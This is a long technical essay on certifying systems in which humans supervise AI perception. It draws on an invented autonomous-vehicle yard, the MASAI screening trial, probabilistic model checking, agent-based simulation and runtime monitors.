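Delegation doesn't merge the AI's and the person's answers, so each answer keeps the calibration of whoever gave it. However, the router that chooses who answers must identify the cases where the person is better than the AI, which requires finer distinctions as the person becomes more expert. A router that learned all of these distinctions might make the person unnecessary. If the person relies on information that the router cannot observe, such as a shout over the radio, even the best possible router will assign some cases to the wrong one. In the yard, a router that called the supervisor only when the AI was unsure would not call if the AI confidently labelled a crouching worker as a pallet.

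Certificates for the AI and the person therefore don't apply to their combined output. The owner would have to check the combined output's stated probabilities separately in good and poor light.

### Treating readers and cases as samples

To measure a pair's performance, testers have to choose both people and cases, and either sample may be unrepresentative. The earlier calculation for supervisors allowed for results that cluster by person, but results also cluster by case. If one recorded obstacle is nearly invisible, all 72 supervisors may miss it, and the owner will have learned about only that obstacle.

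Medical researchers handle this with multi-reader, multi-case studies. In the usual design, every reader judges every case twice, once with the AI and once without, with a gap in between so that they forget the images. The analysis treats the readers as a random sample of the readers who might use the AI and the cases as a random sample of those it might meet. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the AI's average benefit is:

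variance = (variance between readers / number of readers) + (variance between cases / number of cases) + (remaining variance / number of readings per condition)

Suppose that the benefit has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between readers and 20 points between cases, and that the remaining variation in a single comparison has a standard deviation of 40 points. With 15 readers and 200 cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 points. An analyst who treated the 3,000 comparisons as independent would calculate a margin of 1.6 points. Increasing the number of readers to 150 would reduce the true margin only to 2.9 points, because the study would still use the same 200 cases.

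In the British trial that preceded the Alberdi experiment, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the CAD tool, at least a week apart. The tool had no significant effect on the share of cancers or of healthy patients that readers judged correctly. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a reader's two decisions about the same case differed 28% of the time. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency, but readers also tended to make better decisions with the tool on healthy patients they had been unsure about, an effect that the averages had hidden.

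The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed. Fifty readers using the tool made about 800 judgements of those cancers, but an estimate of how often readers miss a cancer that the tool has missed would still depend on about 16 cases. A study can be large enough to show whether an AI helps on average but far too small to show what happens when it fails.

### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial in routine service directly measures how the AI and the human perform together, without artificial cases or volunteers who know they are being tested. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest completed trial of this kind in breast screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists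 read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. These are the closest screening equivalent of joint failures, although some may have been absent or too small to see at the examination.

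| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and the data narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases, so the result does not establish that AI reduces them.

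The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity increases with every extra cancer found, whether or not it would have surfaced within two years, and screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been about 78% with AI and 74% without. The practical case for the AI is stronger than this suggests, because it also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University.

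The trial compared whole systems, so the published rates do not show how many cancers the single radiologist caught among those the AI had rated as low risk. A hospital that uses another AI, or a different score for deciding who gets a second reader, will have to estimate how the result changes. A model of the components, like the one by Strigini and colleagues, is useful for that estimate even after a successful trial. A British study will provide more direct evidence. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces the three-year study of nearly 700,000 women, which will test whether most images need only one specialist when AI assists.

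### Waiting for failures or staging them

The yard's owner could also measure joint failures in service. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors overlook fewer than 1 in 100 of the AI's misses, the owner needs to observe 299 misses, all caught by a supervisor. The AI misses one obstacle in 1,000, so observing 299 misses would take about 299,000 encounters, or three years.

The owner would also need an independent record to find the misses, such as data from a laser scanner beside the track or a later review of the video. When the AI and the supervisor both overlook an obstacle and the vehicle happens to pass it safely, neither of them reports anything. If the true conditional miss rate is 20%, both will miss about 60 obstacles while the owner collects the evidence.

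Disproving the claim is much quicker than proving it. At a conditional miss rate of 20%, there is a 96% chance that the supervisor fails to catch at least one of the first 15 AI misses, and the fleet produces 15 misses in about eight weeks. A short trial at walking pace, with dummies instead of people, could therefore expose an unsafe pairing of AI and supervisor.

The owner can instead stage failures, but the estimate then depends on which failures the owner stages. Suppose the technicians secretly switch off the AI's braking for randomly chosen obstacles. Of these obstacles, 99% will be in good light, whereas 80% of the AI's real misses happen in poor light. The following results use the yard's invented miss rates, including those for over-reliance.

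| Obstacles shown | Supervisor's belief | Share missed | What the test captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Working alone | 1.0% | Ordinary miss rate |
| Chosen at random | AI is braking | 1.9% | Over-reliance only |
| Real AI misses | Working alone | 20% | Shared difficulty only |
| Real AI misses | AI is braking | 32% | Both |

Only the fourth test measures the conditional miss rate, though the second looks realistic and gives a reassuring result. The owner can also estimate this rate by staging failures in both lights and weighting each result by the share of the AI's real misses that occur in that light: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 1.52% ≈ 32%. Calculating those shares requires a collection of real misses, so the technicians should keep every one they find in testing.

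As in the earlier supervisor trials, staging also makes failures more common than they are in service. Radiologists may unknowingly change how readily they flag an image when a list contains more cancers than usual, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Alberdi and colleagues found signs that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the tool to miss. Frequent failures probably lower the measured miss rate, so a staged result of 32% would be strong evidence against the yard's design, but a result below 1% would be much weaker evidence for it.

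## Modelling and simulating the human and the AI as one system

The yard's owner cannot stage every combination of conditions in the hazard analysis. Five factors, such as the light, the hour of the shift and the kind of obstacle, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations, and staging 299 failures in each would take more than 300,000 trials. Some combinations are also too dangerous to stage, such as a worker kneeling in front of a moving vehicle at dusk while the supervisor is helping another vehicle. A computer model can simulate them all without endangering anyone.

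Building a model also forces people to make their assumptions explicit. An applicant may write in a safety case that supervisors are "normally attentive", but to run a model they have to replace "normally" with a number, and a certifier can then challenge that number. However, the results describe only the model, so the applicant still has to show that real people behave as the model predicts.

### Calculating a probability from states and transitions

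In probabilistic model checking, the analyst lists a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in one step. This model is called a Markov chain. The analyst then writes the property to check in a formal language, for example that the probability of reaching the goal without a collision is at least 0.9. A program such as PRISM solves the equations for all possible paths and returns the probability. The result has no sampling error, unlike a simulation's. It also accounts for what the rest of the system does with a neural network's output, which a proof about the network alone does not.

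*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeepDECS and explains it with a mobile robot that stops at a waypoint before travelling on. Another moving machine is nearby 80% of the time, and when it is, the two are on a collision course 25% of the time. A robot that never waited would collide with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, twice what the requirement allows. With perfect perception, the robot could wait whenever it was on a collision course and never collide.

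The actual robot relies on a neural network that recognises 91% of collision courses and 78% of safe ones. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, each look has three possible outcomes:

- It sets off into a collision, with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.018.
- It sets off safely, with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.668.
- It waits and looks again, with probability 0.314.

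The odds are the same each time the robot looks, so the probability that it eventually collides is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.668), or about 2.6%, which meets the requirement. A model checker does the same calculation for systems with far more states. DeepDECS also searches for the best rules for when to wait, since waiting more often reduces collisions but makes the robot take longer.

The rules can depend on how reliable the network is at that moment. In one version, DeepDECS separates predictions with a corrected confidence of at least 0.8 from the rest. In 49,000 test cases, the network recognised 95% of the safe courses in the high-confidence group but only 50% of those in the other group. The method uses the confidence values only to form the groups, then measures the error rate in each.

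### Joining a network's errors to a driver's attention

Calinescu's group also applied model checking to people in SafeSCAD, a project on cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) described the design while it was still in progress. Sensors track the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, along with the car's speed and position. A neural network predicts whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how quickly and how well. The system uses the prediction to class the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller decides which alerts to give and whether to slow the car.

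Alerts annoy the driver, and slowing down lengthens the journey, so the controller has to balance both against the risk. Even with two alerts and two speeds, there are more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. A genetic algorithm searched them by combining and varying the best candidates found so far, and a model checker calculated each candidate's risk, nuisance and progress over a four-hour drive. The search took about 99 seconds.

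The driver was much harder to model than the controller. The Markov chain needs a rate for each change in attention under each combination of alerts and speed, up to 48 rates even in this small version. Calinescu and colleagues found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggested estimating the rates from published studies, experiments, or recordings of cars in use, such as those insurers collect from new drivers.

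The 2024 work added the network's measured errors. This version has three kinds of alert (visual, acoustic and vibrating) and sets limits on the expected risk and nuisance over a 45-minute drive. Calinescu and colleagues took their data from a single driving-simulator study, using 60% to train the network, 15% to calibrate and validate it, and 25% to measure how often it mistook one level of attention for another. They put these error rates into the same Markov chain as the changes in the driver's attention. For comparison, they designed controllers as if the network were always right. Once the model included the network's errors, all of those controllers were predicted to break at least one of the limits, and the results differed considerably from the original predictions.

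In the model, the method guarantees that a controller keeps the expected risk and nuisance within the limits. These are averages over many journeys, so a single journey may exceed the limits. The guarantee also depends on test data that represent real use. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a camera system trained in summer that later has to cope with snow. They calculated the results and did not test the controllers with drivers. They also do not state that the test data came from different people than the training data, so the network could make more errors with a new driver.

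A certifier could also object that the calculation treats the measured error rates as exact, although they come from a limited test, and that it treats the network's errors as independent between readings. A network that misclassifies a driver's blank stare as attention will probably do so again a moment later, so repeated readings may protect the driver less than the model implies.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) adapts to changing conditions by computing a new controller during operation from an updated network's error rates. Nobody could review each new controller beforehand, so a certifier would have to approve the procedure that produces them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) models systems without a person and measures the network's errors separately for each environmental condition. The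 yard would also need separate measurements, at least for good and poor light.

### A supervisor who drifts in and out of attention

A Markov chain with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that an attentive supervisor becomes distracted with probability 0.02 in any minute, and that a distracted one recovers with probability 0.08. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance, so if d is the share of time spent distracted:

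(1 − d) × 0.02 = d × 0.08, so d = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%

If the supervisor misses 2% of the AI's failures when attentive and 60% when distracted, the overall miss rate is:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%

The owner could get this average without a Markov chain, by filming supervisors and measuring how much of the time they are distracted. The chain is useful when timing matters. For example, a ten-minute trial that starts with an alert supervisor would give a miss rate of only 6% or 7%, because there is little time to become distracted. If a vehicle fails to detect the same grey trolley on two laps a minute apart, the supervisor misses it both times with a probability of 6.7%. Multiplying 13.6% by itself gives 1.8%, which is too low because a supervisor who is distracted on the first lap usually still is on the second.

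Nobody is likely to know the 0.02 exactly. If it could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, the overall miss rate could be from about 8% to 21%, or about 8 to 21 unhandled obstacles a year if the AI misses 100. Even this range may be too narrow, because the Uber safety driver in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and a supervisor distracted that often would miss about 22% of the AI's failures.

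### Modelling many agents at once

Classifying each component as either working or failed is too simple when several people and machines react to each other. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) argues that fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, have similar limits to failure modes and effects analysis because engineers developed both for physical parts that break, not for software, AI or people.

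Stroeve and Everdij work at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, which has been developing agent-based dynamic risk models of air traffic for more than two decades. Each pilot, controller, aircraft and alarm in such a model is an agent with its own states and rules. Each person also has a picture of what the others are doing, which may be wrong. For example, a controller may believe that an aircraft is waiting beside the runway when it has already started to cross. In each run, the program simulates all the agents together over time, draws reaction times and errors at random, and records whether the aircraft collide. The estimated risk is the share of runs that end in a collision.

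Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting Safety Assessments of a Runway Incursion Scenario*, compared an agent-based model with an event tree, which follows a fixed sequence of successes and failures. The two methods differed considerably on how people and technical systems affected the accident risk. In the agent-based model, the risk emerged from interactions between agents and could not be worked out from the performance of individual agents. Runway collisions are too rare to show which method was more accurate.

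The yard could have a similar interaction. Low sun may make the vehicles request help more often, and each request makes the supervisor look away from the other vehicle. Suppose that requests occupy the supervisor 10% of the time overall, but half the time in poor light, which accounts for 1% of encounters. Because 80% of the AI's misses happen in poor light, the supervisor would be busy during about 42% of all misses. An agent-based model can derive this figure from the rules for the camera, the vehicles and the supervisor, so nobody has to know it beforehand.

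SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, funded the HUCAN project to help developers prepare for certification from the early stages of design. *HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, includes agent-based simulation in a toolbox of 15 methods. In a HUCAN assessment, the team first describes the people, machines and procedures as one system. It then lists everything that may vary, from ordinary reaction times to rare failures, and builds critical scenarios from these variations. It assesses the scenarios in up to ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability. If the result is too uncertain to show whether the design is acceptable, the team gathers more data or improves the model and repeats the assessment. Developers can use agent-based simulation while the design is still only a concept, and run simulator trials with people once they have a prototype.

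The HUCAN framework organises an assessment but does not provide an accepted risk figure. Stroeve and colleagues applied it to the AI runway assistant that Kirwan's team had reviewed. They describe the insights so far as qualitative, because such systems are still in research and development. The framework excludes generative AI and AI that keeps adapting.

An assessment team can compare a system's risk either with a fixed limit or with the risk of an existing system. Simulation is better suited to the second comparison, because an error in the human model affects both designs and may partly cancel out. The error will not cancel out if the new design changes how people behave, as AI often does.

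### Simulating rare events

A simulation that estimates risk by counting accidents needs many runs if accidents are rare. Estimating a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs. The yard's target of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires 10 million simulated encounters, which a computer can manage, while aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour requires 100 billion simulated flight hours.

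Rare-event simulation produces accidents in fewer runs. One technique, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for this when estimating the accident rate. For example, if the AI misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the simulation makes it miss 1 in 10, each collision that follows a miss counts as a hundredth of a collision.

Another technique, splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. The program starts 1,000 runs, saves the situation in each one that reaches the first stage, such as a vehicle failing to brake for a worker, and starts 1,000 new runs from the saved situations. It repeats this until some runs end in an accident. If there are five stages and 1 run in 20 gets through each, the probability of an accident is (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. Under ideal conditions, 5,000 of these partial runs give as precise an estimate as about 34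 million complete ones.

Gains in practice can be much smaller. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested an entire automated driving system in simulated highway traffic and found importance sampling 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary simulation. If the analyst makes the wrong failures more common, the simulation may almost never follow an important route to an accident, and the estimate will then look precise but be too low.

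Faster calculation allows more simulation runs but adds no evidence about how people behave. If the simulated supervisor cannot fall asleep, no number of runs will produce an accident caused by a sleeping supervisor.

### Putting real people in the simulator

Human-in-the-loop simulation uses a real person in place of the modelled one and simulates the rest. The yard's supervisor could sit at the usual console while a computer generates the vehicles, the workers and the AI's errors. The owner could then stage near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage in the yard. But simulating an eight-hour shift takes eight hours, so these trials cannot produce the millions of encounters that a computer model can. They are more useful for estimating the rates that go into the model and for finding out whether people do anything the modeller did not expect.

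Developers can start simulating the combined system before the AI exists by running a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a hidden person plays the AI. This works well for testing displays and handovers. To test oversight, developers would need to give the hidden person a script based on a real neural network's errors, because someone improvising would tend to make human mistakes, which another human may find easier to spot.

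Like other staged trials, simulator trials probably understate how often supervisors miss failures, and a model based on them will have the same bias.

### What makes a model of a person credible

Engineers trust models of metal fatigue because they have compared them with a long record of experiments. No such record exists yet for models of people supervising AI, so each applicant has to provide evidence that its model can be trusted.

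A certifier can begin by checking where each number in the model came from. The best source is data from people like the intended users doing the same task with the same AI. The applicant should mark each number as measured, borrowed from another setting or guessed.

The modeller should then predict the behaviour of people whose data was not used to build the model. Dividing the recordings at random is not enough, because the same person's habits would appear in both sets. With 15 supervisors, the owner could fit the model to data from ten and predict how the other five behave.

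The predictions need to cover whatever the safety argument relies on. In the two-state example, the average lapse lasts 12.5 minutes (1/0.08), which the owner could check against recordings. Suppose the recordings show that lapses last only half a minute on average but happen more often. If supervisors were still distracted for 20% of the time, the model would correctly predict that they miss 13.6% of the AI's failures, but it would overestimate the chance of missing both of two failures a minute apart, giving 6.7% instead of about 2.3%.

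Sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer depends on each input. Here the owner changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Range tried | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming distracted, per minute | 0.01 to 0.04 | 8% to 21% |
| Chance of recovering, per minute | 0.04 to 0.16 | 21% to 8% |
| Miss rate when distracted | 40% to 80% | 10% to 18% |
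| Miss rate when attentive | 1% to 4% | 13% to 15% |

The owner should therefore measure distraction before spending money on a more precise miss rate for attentive supervisors. Changing the inputs one at a time also understates the uncertainty. The overall miss rate is 3% when all four inputs are at their best values and 42% when all four are at their worst. That range is far too wide to support a safety claim for the design, but the model can still justify rejecting it, because even 3% is well above the 1% that the yard's original calculation requires.

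The effect of behaviour that the modeller left out is harder to judge. In the two-state chain, a supervisor is as likely to become distracted in the first hour of a shift as in the eighth. The modeller could add states for fatigue, but each new state needs more rates. The rates in the SafeSCAD model likewise imply that a driver reacts to the hundredth alert the same way as to the first.

People may also work around a protection. Autopilot Buddy was a weight that drivers attached to a Tesla's steering wheel to prevent the car from warning them when they took their hands off it. In 2018 the US road safety regulator told the maker to stop selling the device. A model with only attentive and inattentive drivers leaves out drivers who have disabled the warnings.

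*Structured Assessment of Bias and Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Simulated Accident Risk* (Everdij, Blom and Stroeve, 2006) proposes a way to handle a model's known omissions. Analysts list the differences between the model and reality, judge how much each could raise or lower the risk, and adjust the risk estimate and its range. HUCAN's toolbox includes an analysis of bias, uncertainty and sensitivity for the same purpose. Much of this still relies on expert judgement, and analysts can list only the differences that someone has noticed.

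Modellers reply that a safety case without a model depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. An expert who expects the supervisor to catch the AI's errors is also assuming something about how often supervisors look away, for how long, and what they miss. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly use trim to counter the forces from an unintended MCAS activation. If its engineers had modelled the crew, they would have had to give that response a time and a probability, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if one crew in ten took longer.

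This is a good reason to build a model, but it does not make the model's output reliable. Reviewers can question an expert's opinion more easily than thousands of lines of simulation code, and a figure such as 13.6% can seem more certain than the guesses behind it. The applicant should give the certifier the working model as well as its results, so that the certifier can change the inputs and see when the system stops meeting its target. In the two-state example, the certifier would find that better attention alone is not enough to meet the target, because even a supervisor who is never distracted misses 2% of the AI's failures.

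## Monitors, operating limits and fallback

With the miss rates assumed so far, the yard's AI and supervisor both miss the same obstacle about 20 times a year, but the target allows only one such miss. The owner would struggle to make either 20 times better and prove it. The owner could instead add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks for danger during operation and triggers a safe response. A monitor can be much simpler than the AI, so engineers may be able to prove that it works.

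### Moving the proof to a simpler part

The usual design is the simplex architecture. An unproven component normally controls the system, and a monitor checks whether this remains safe. If not, a switch gives control to a simpler fallback that the developer has proven safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating them during operation, and developers must design a new switching rule for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller itself verifiable.

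ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers this "run-time assurance" as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers cannot certify by traditional methods. It also lets developers upgrade the unproven function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would greatly help when a neural network needs retraining.

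Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the safe response) must each meet the assurance level that the unproven function would otherwise have needed. For every condition in which the unproven function operates, the developer also needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

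The monitor must also act early enough for the recovery to work. The yard's vehicle travels at 4 metres per second and needs 4 metres for an emergency stop. If an onboard monitor and switch take half a second to react, the vehicle covers another 2 metres first, so the monitor must trigger at least 6 metres from an obstacle. The AI normally brakes at 10 metres, so a trigger at 7 metres would let it brake first and still leave a margin of 1 metre.

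Recognising a person 7 metres away without AI is difficult. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes guards that need no AI, which engineers can assure by conventional means, from guards that depend on it. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace can have a guard that needs no AI, because an ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but only if it has the positions of the objects around the car. If those positions come from the car's own AI, the check will also miss any pedestrian that the AI missed.

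### What the three kinds of monitor can detect

Adelard divides automated monitors into those that watch the environment, the AI's internal health and the AI's behaviour.

An environment monitor checks that the system is inside its operational domain. This is easy for speed or location but hard for many properties of an image. For example, Adelard says that if an object detector is designed for certain lighting conditions, it may be infeasible with current technology to tell whether an image meets them. The system's owner can narrow the domain to conditions that instruments can check, or change the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and a sensor that confirms there is enough light.

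The training data also set part of the domain, and that part is undocumented. A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs has to learn what a familiar input looks like from the same data. If the data contain mislabelled images or few night scenes, the monitor's standard for what is familiar will have the same defects as the detector. Adelard concludes that developers should not rely heavily on such monitors at present, and notes that improving them can make the AI's predictions less accurate.

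Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three things a monitor might check: whether conditions are inside the operational domain, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model can handle the input. Their application is software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They cite earlier work showing that the second check is at best a rough proxy for the third, because models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

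Health monitors check the AI itself for signs of trouble, such as low confidence or unstable output. Adelard expects them to have many of the same assurance problems as the AI, because they are nearly always part of it or dependent on its outputs. A monitor that relies on the AI's confidence score will also miss errors where that score is high.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how much health monitors help when a detector misses people. They set each monitor to reject images it classified as unsafe, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of safe images. They then counted how many of the people in the accepted images the detector had found.

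| Monitor | People detected in accepted images |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution methods | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| New method, trained to predict missed people | 84.5% |

The standard methods made almost no difference. The new method compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a warning. It works much better on ordinary photographs, but about 15% of the people in the accepted images still go undetected. Zimmermann and colleagues claim large gains over the standard methods on drawings, paintings and other altered images, but the average lead over one of those methods was only 1.4 percentage points, and two standard methods did better on sketches. The second network is also a learned component, so it would need assurance too. False alarms are also an obstacle. At ten images a second, wrongly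 rejecting 5% of safe images would produce one false alarm every two seconds on average.

Behaviour monitors check the AI's output against fixed limits, such as a cap on a vehicle's speed or a boundary it must not cross. For some tasks, conventional software can check a complete answer before anyone uses it. For example, if an AI proposes a sequence of plant operations, engineers could run the sequence on a simulation first. Such a system can be useful even if most of the AI's proposals fail the check. However, a behaviour monitor can only reject outputs that it can identify as wrong. It would not catch a false "no obstacle ahead" from the yard's detector, because the track is usually clear and the output is plausible.

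### A light sensor for the yard

Because poor light accounts for nearly all of the joint failures, the yard's owner considers an ordinary light sensor that stops a vehicle when the light is poor. Assume for now that a stopped vehicle is safe. Encounters in poor light produce 20 joint failures a year and those in good light about 0.15. If the sensor catches a share c of the poor-light encounters, the number of joint failures per 100,000 encounters is:

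20 × (1 − c) + 0.15

If the sensor catches 80% of joint failures, about 4 a year remain, well above the target of 1. To meet the target, it must catch roughly 96%, or about 98% if over-reliance raises joint failures to 32 a year.

If the owner makes the sensor more sensitive, it will detect poor light more often but also stop more vehicles in good light. The false-stop rates below are invented.

| Setting | Poor-light encounters caught | Good-light encounters with a needless stop | Stops a year | Joint failures left |
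|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 80% | 0.5% | about 1,300 | 4.1 |
| Medium | 96% | 2% | about 2,900 | 0.9 |
| High | 99% | 10% | about 10,900 | 0.3 |

At the medium setting, only about 19 of the 2,900 stops, or one in 150, prevent a joint failure. If a supervisor needs two minutes to check the scene and approve each restart, the stops take up nearly 100 hours a year. Supervisors may also start approving restarts without checking the scene.

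A stop may not be safe, because the vehicle has to restart afterwards and someone may be kneeling by a wheel when it does. If one restart in 1,000 sends a vehicle towards a person, 2,900 restarts a year will do so about three times, which is more than the target allows for unhandled obstacles of every kind. The owner therefore has to include restarts in the calculation.

The 80% and 96% figures also assume that the poor-light encounters the sensor misses are no more dangerous than those it catches. A meter that measures overall brightness would detect dusk but could easily register low sun as good light. When we divided poor light equally between dusk and low sun, low sun caused nearly all of the 34 joint failures. A sensor that caught every encounter at dusk and 60% of those in low sun would catch 80% overall but still leave about 14 joint failures. The owner should test the sensor on recordings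 of the AI's real misses. For low sun, conventional software may work better than a light meter because it can use the date, the time and the vehicle's heading to calculate when the sun will shine into a camera. However, this method would cause needless stops on cloudy days.

### Limits that are both safe and useful

Adelard describes two regions of operation, one in which the system is safe and one in which the developer knows it works effectively, and says that normal operation should lie inside both. A vehicle that never moves will not hit anybody, for example, but it does not work effectively. Tighter limits are easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using AI.

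Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, show how large the loss can be. Their safety layer for a car finds obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, and conventional geometry instead of a neural network. At a distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle of at least this height:

y = kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The guarantee leads to a speed limit, because the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose that a scanner in the yard has k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres. It would be certain to detect a person lying down, about 0.25 metres high, from 7.5 metres away. With a half-second delay and the vehicle's present brakes, the highest safe speed v satisfies:

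0.5v + v²/4 = 7.5, so v ≈ 4.6 metres per second

The yard's vehicles travel at 4 metres per second, so such a scanner could protect against stationary obstacles even in the dark. The guarantee does not cover people who walk into the vehicle's path or cases where the scanner has failed.

In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the car's AI fail to detect a parked obstacle and ran each test setup ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI alone collided every time, while the safety layer always stopped the car. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless, the AI alone always finished the route. With the safety layer, which could not tell lanes apart, the car finished only 10% of the time. Giving the safety layer the AI's estimate of lane positions raised this to 70%, still without a collision.

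Designers normally forbid a safety layer to use unproven information. Bansal and colleagues prove that it may do so if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the one being guarded nor depends on it. The proof covers the case where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, borrowing the lane estimate makes an accident more likely. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault alone leads to an accident, f₂ the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an accident then rises from f₁ to:

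f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 56%. Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car without reliable lane detection is unsafe anyway. A certifier should still ask how often both functions fail together. "Independent" in the proof means that neither function uses the other's output. Here both came from the same network and sensors, so low sun could make both fail at once, as it does with the yard's AI and supervisor.

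The simplest guards for cars also cover few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was fairly effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that brakes hard for every unidentified object would stop even for an empty cardboard box.

Nuclear plants use several layers of control. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes gently if conditions drift, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest proof, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rare enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, in which a second AI with its own perception would change lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so that the emergency brakes seldom have to act. They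 also propose several backup guards, each suited to one setting, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. The car would then need a reliable way to select the right guard.

### Monitoring the person

Adelard's three categories of monitor also apply to the human supervisor. An environment monitor can check that the supervisor is present and has not exceeded the permitted hours. A health monitor can look for signs of inattention. A behaviour monitor can check whether the supervisor responds correctly to events.

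Most driver-attention systems in cars are health monitors. Older ones measure small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand (or a weight) is on it. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head, gaze and eyelids. None of these signals measures whether the driver understands the traffic.

Published accuracy requirements are modest. The EU's rules on drowsiness warnings, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341, require manufacturers to test their systems on drowsy drivers but accept an average detection rate just above 40%, so a compliant system may miss more than half of cases. That may be reasonable for a system that only advises a driver to take a break, but it would be a poor basis for a safety case that relies on the driver to catch the AI's errors. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry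 has work to do* (2024), rated the safeguards of 11 of 14 partial automation systems as poor. The ratings cover alerts and emergency procedures as well as monitoring, so they do not give an error rate for the cameras.

Even a perfect gaze camera could pass a driver who is not ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. Many had expected the car to avoid it. A test track may encourage such trust, but people supervising systems in service have months, rather than half an hour, to develop it.

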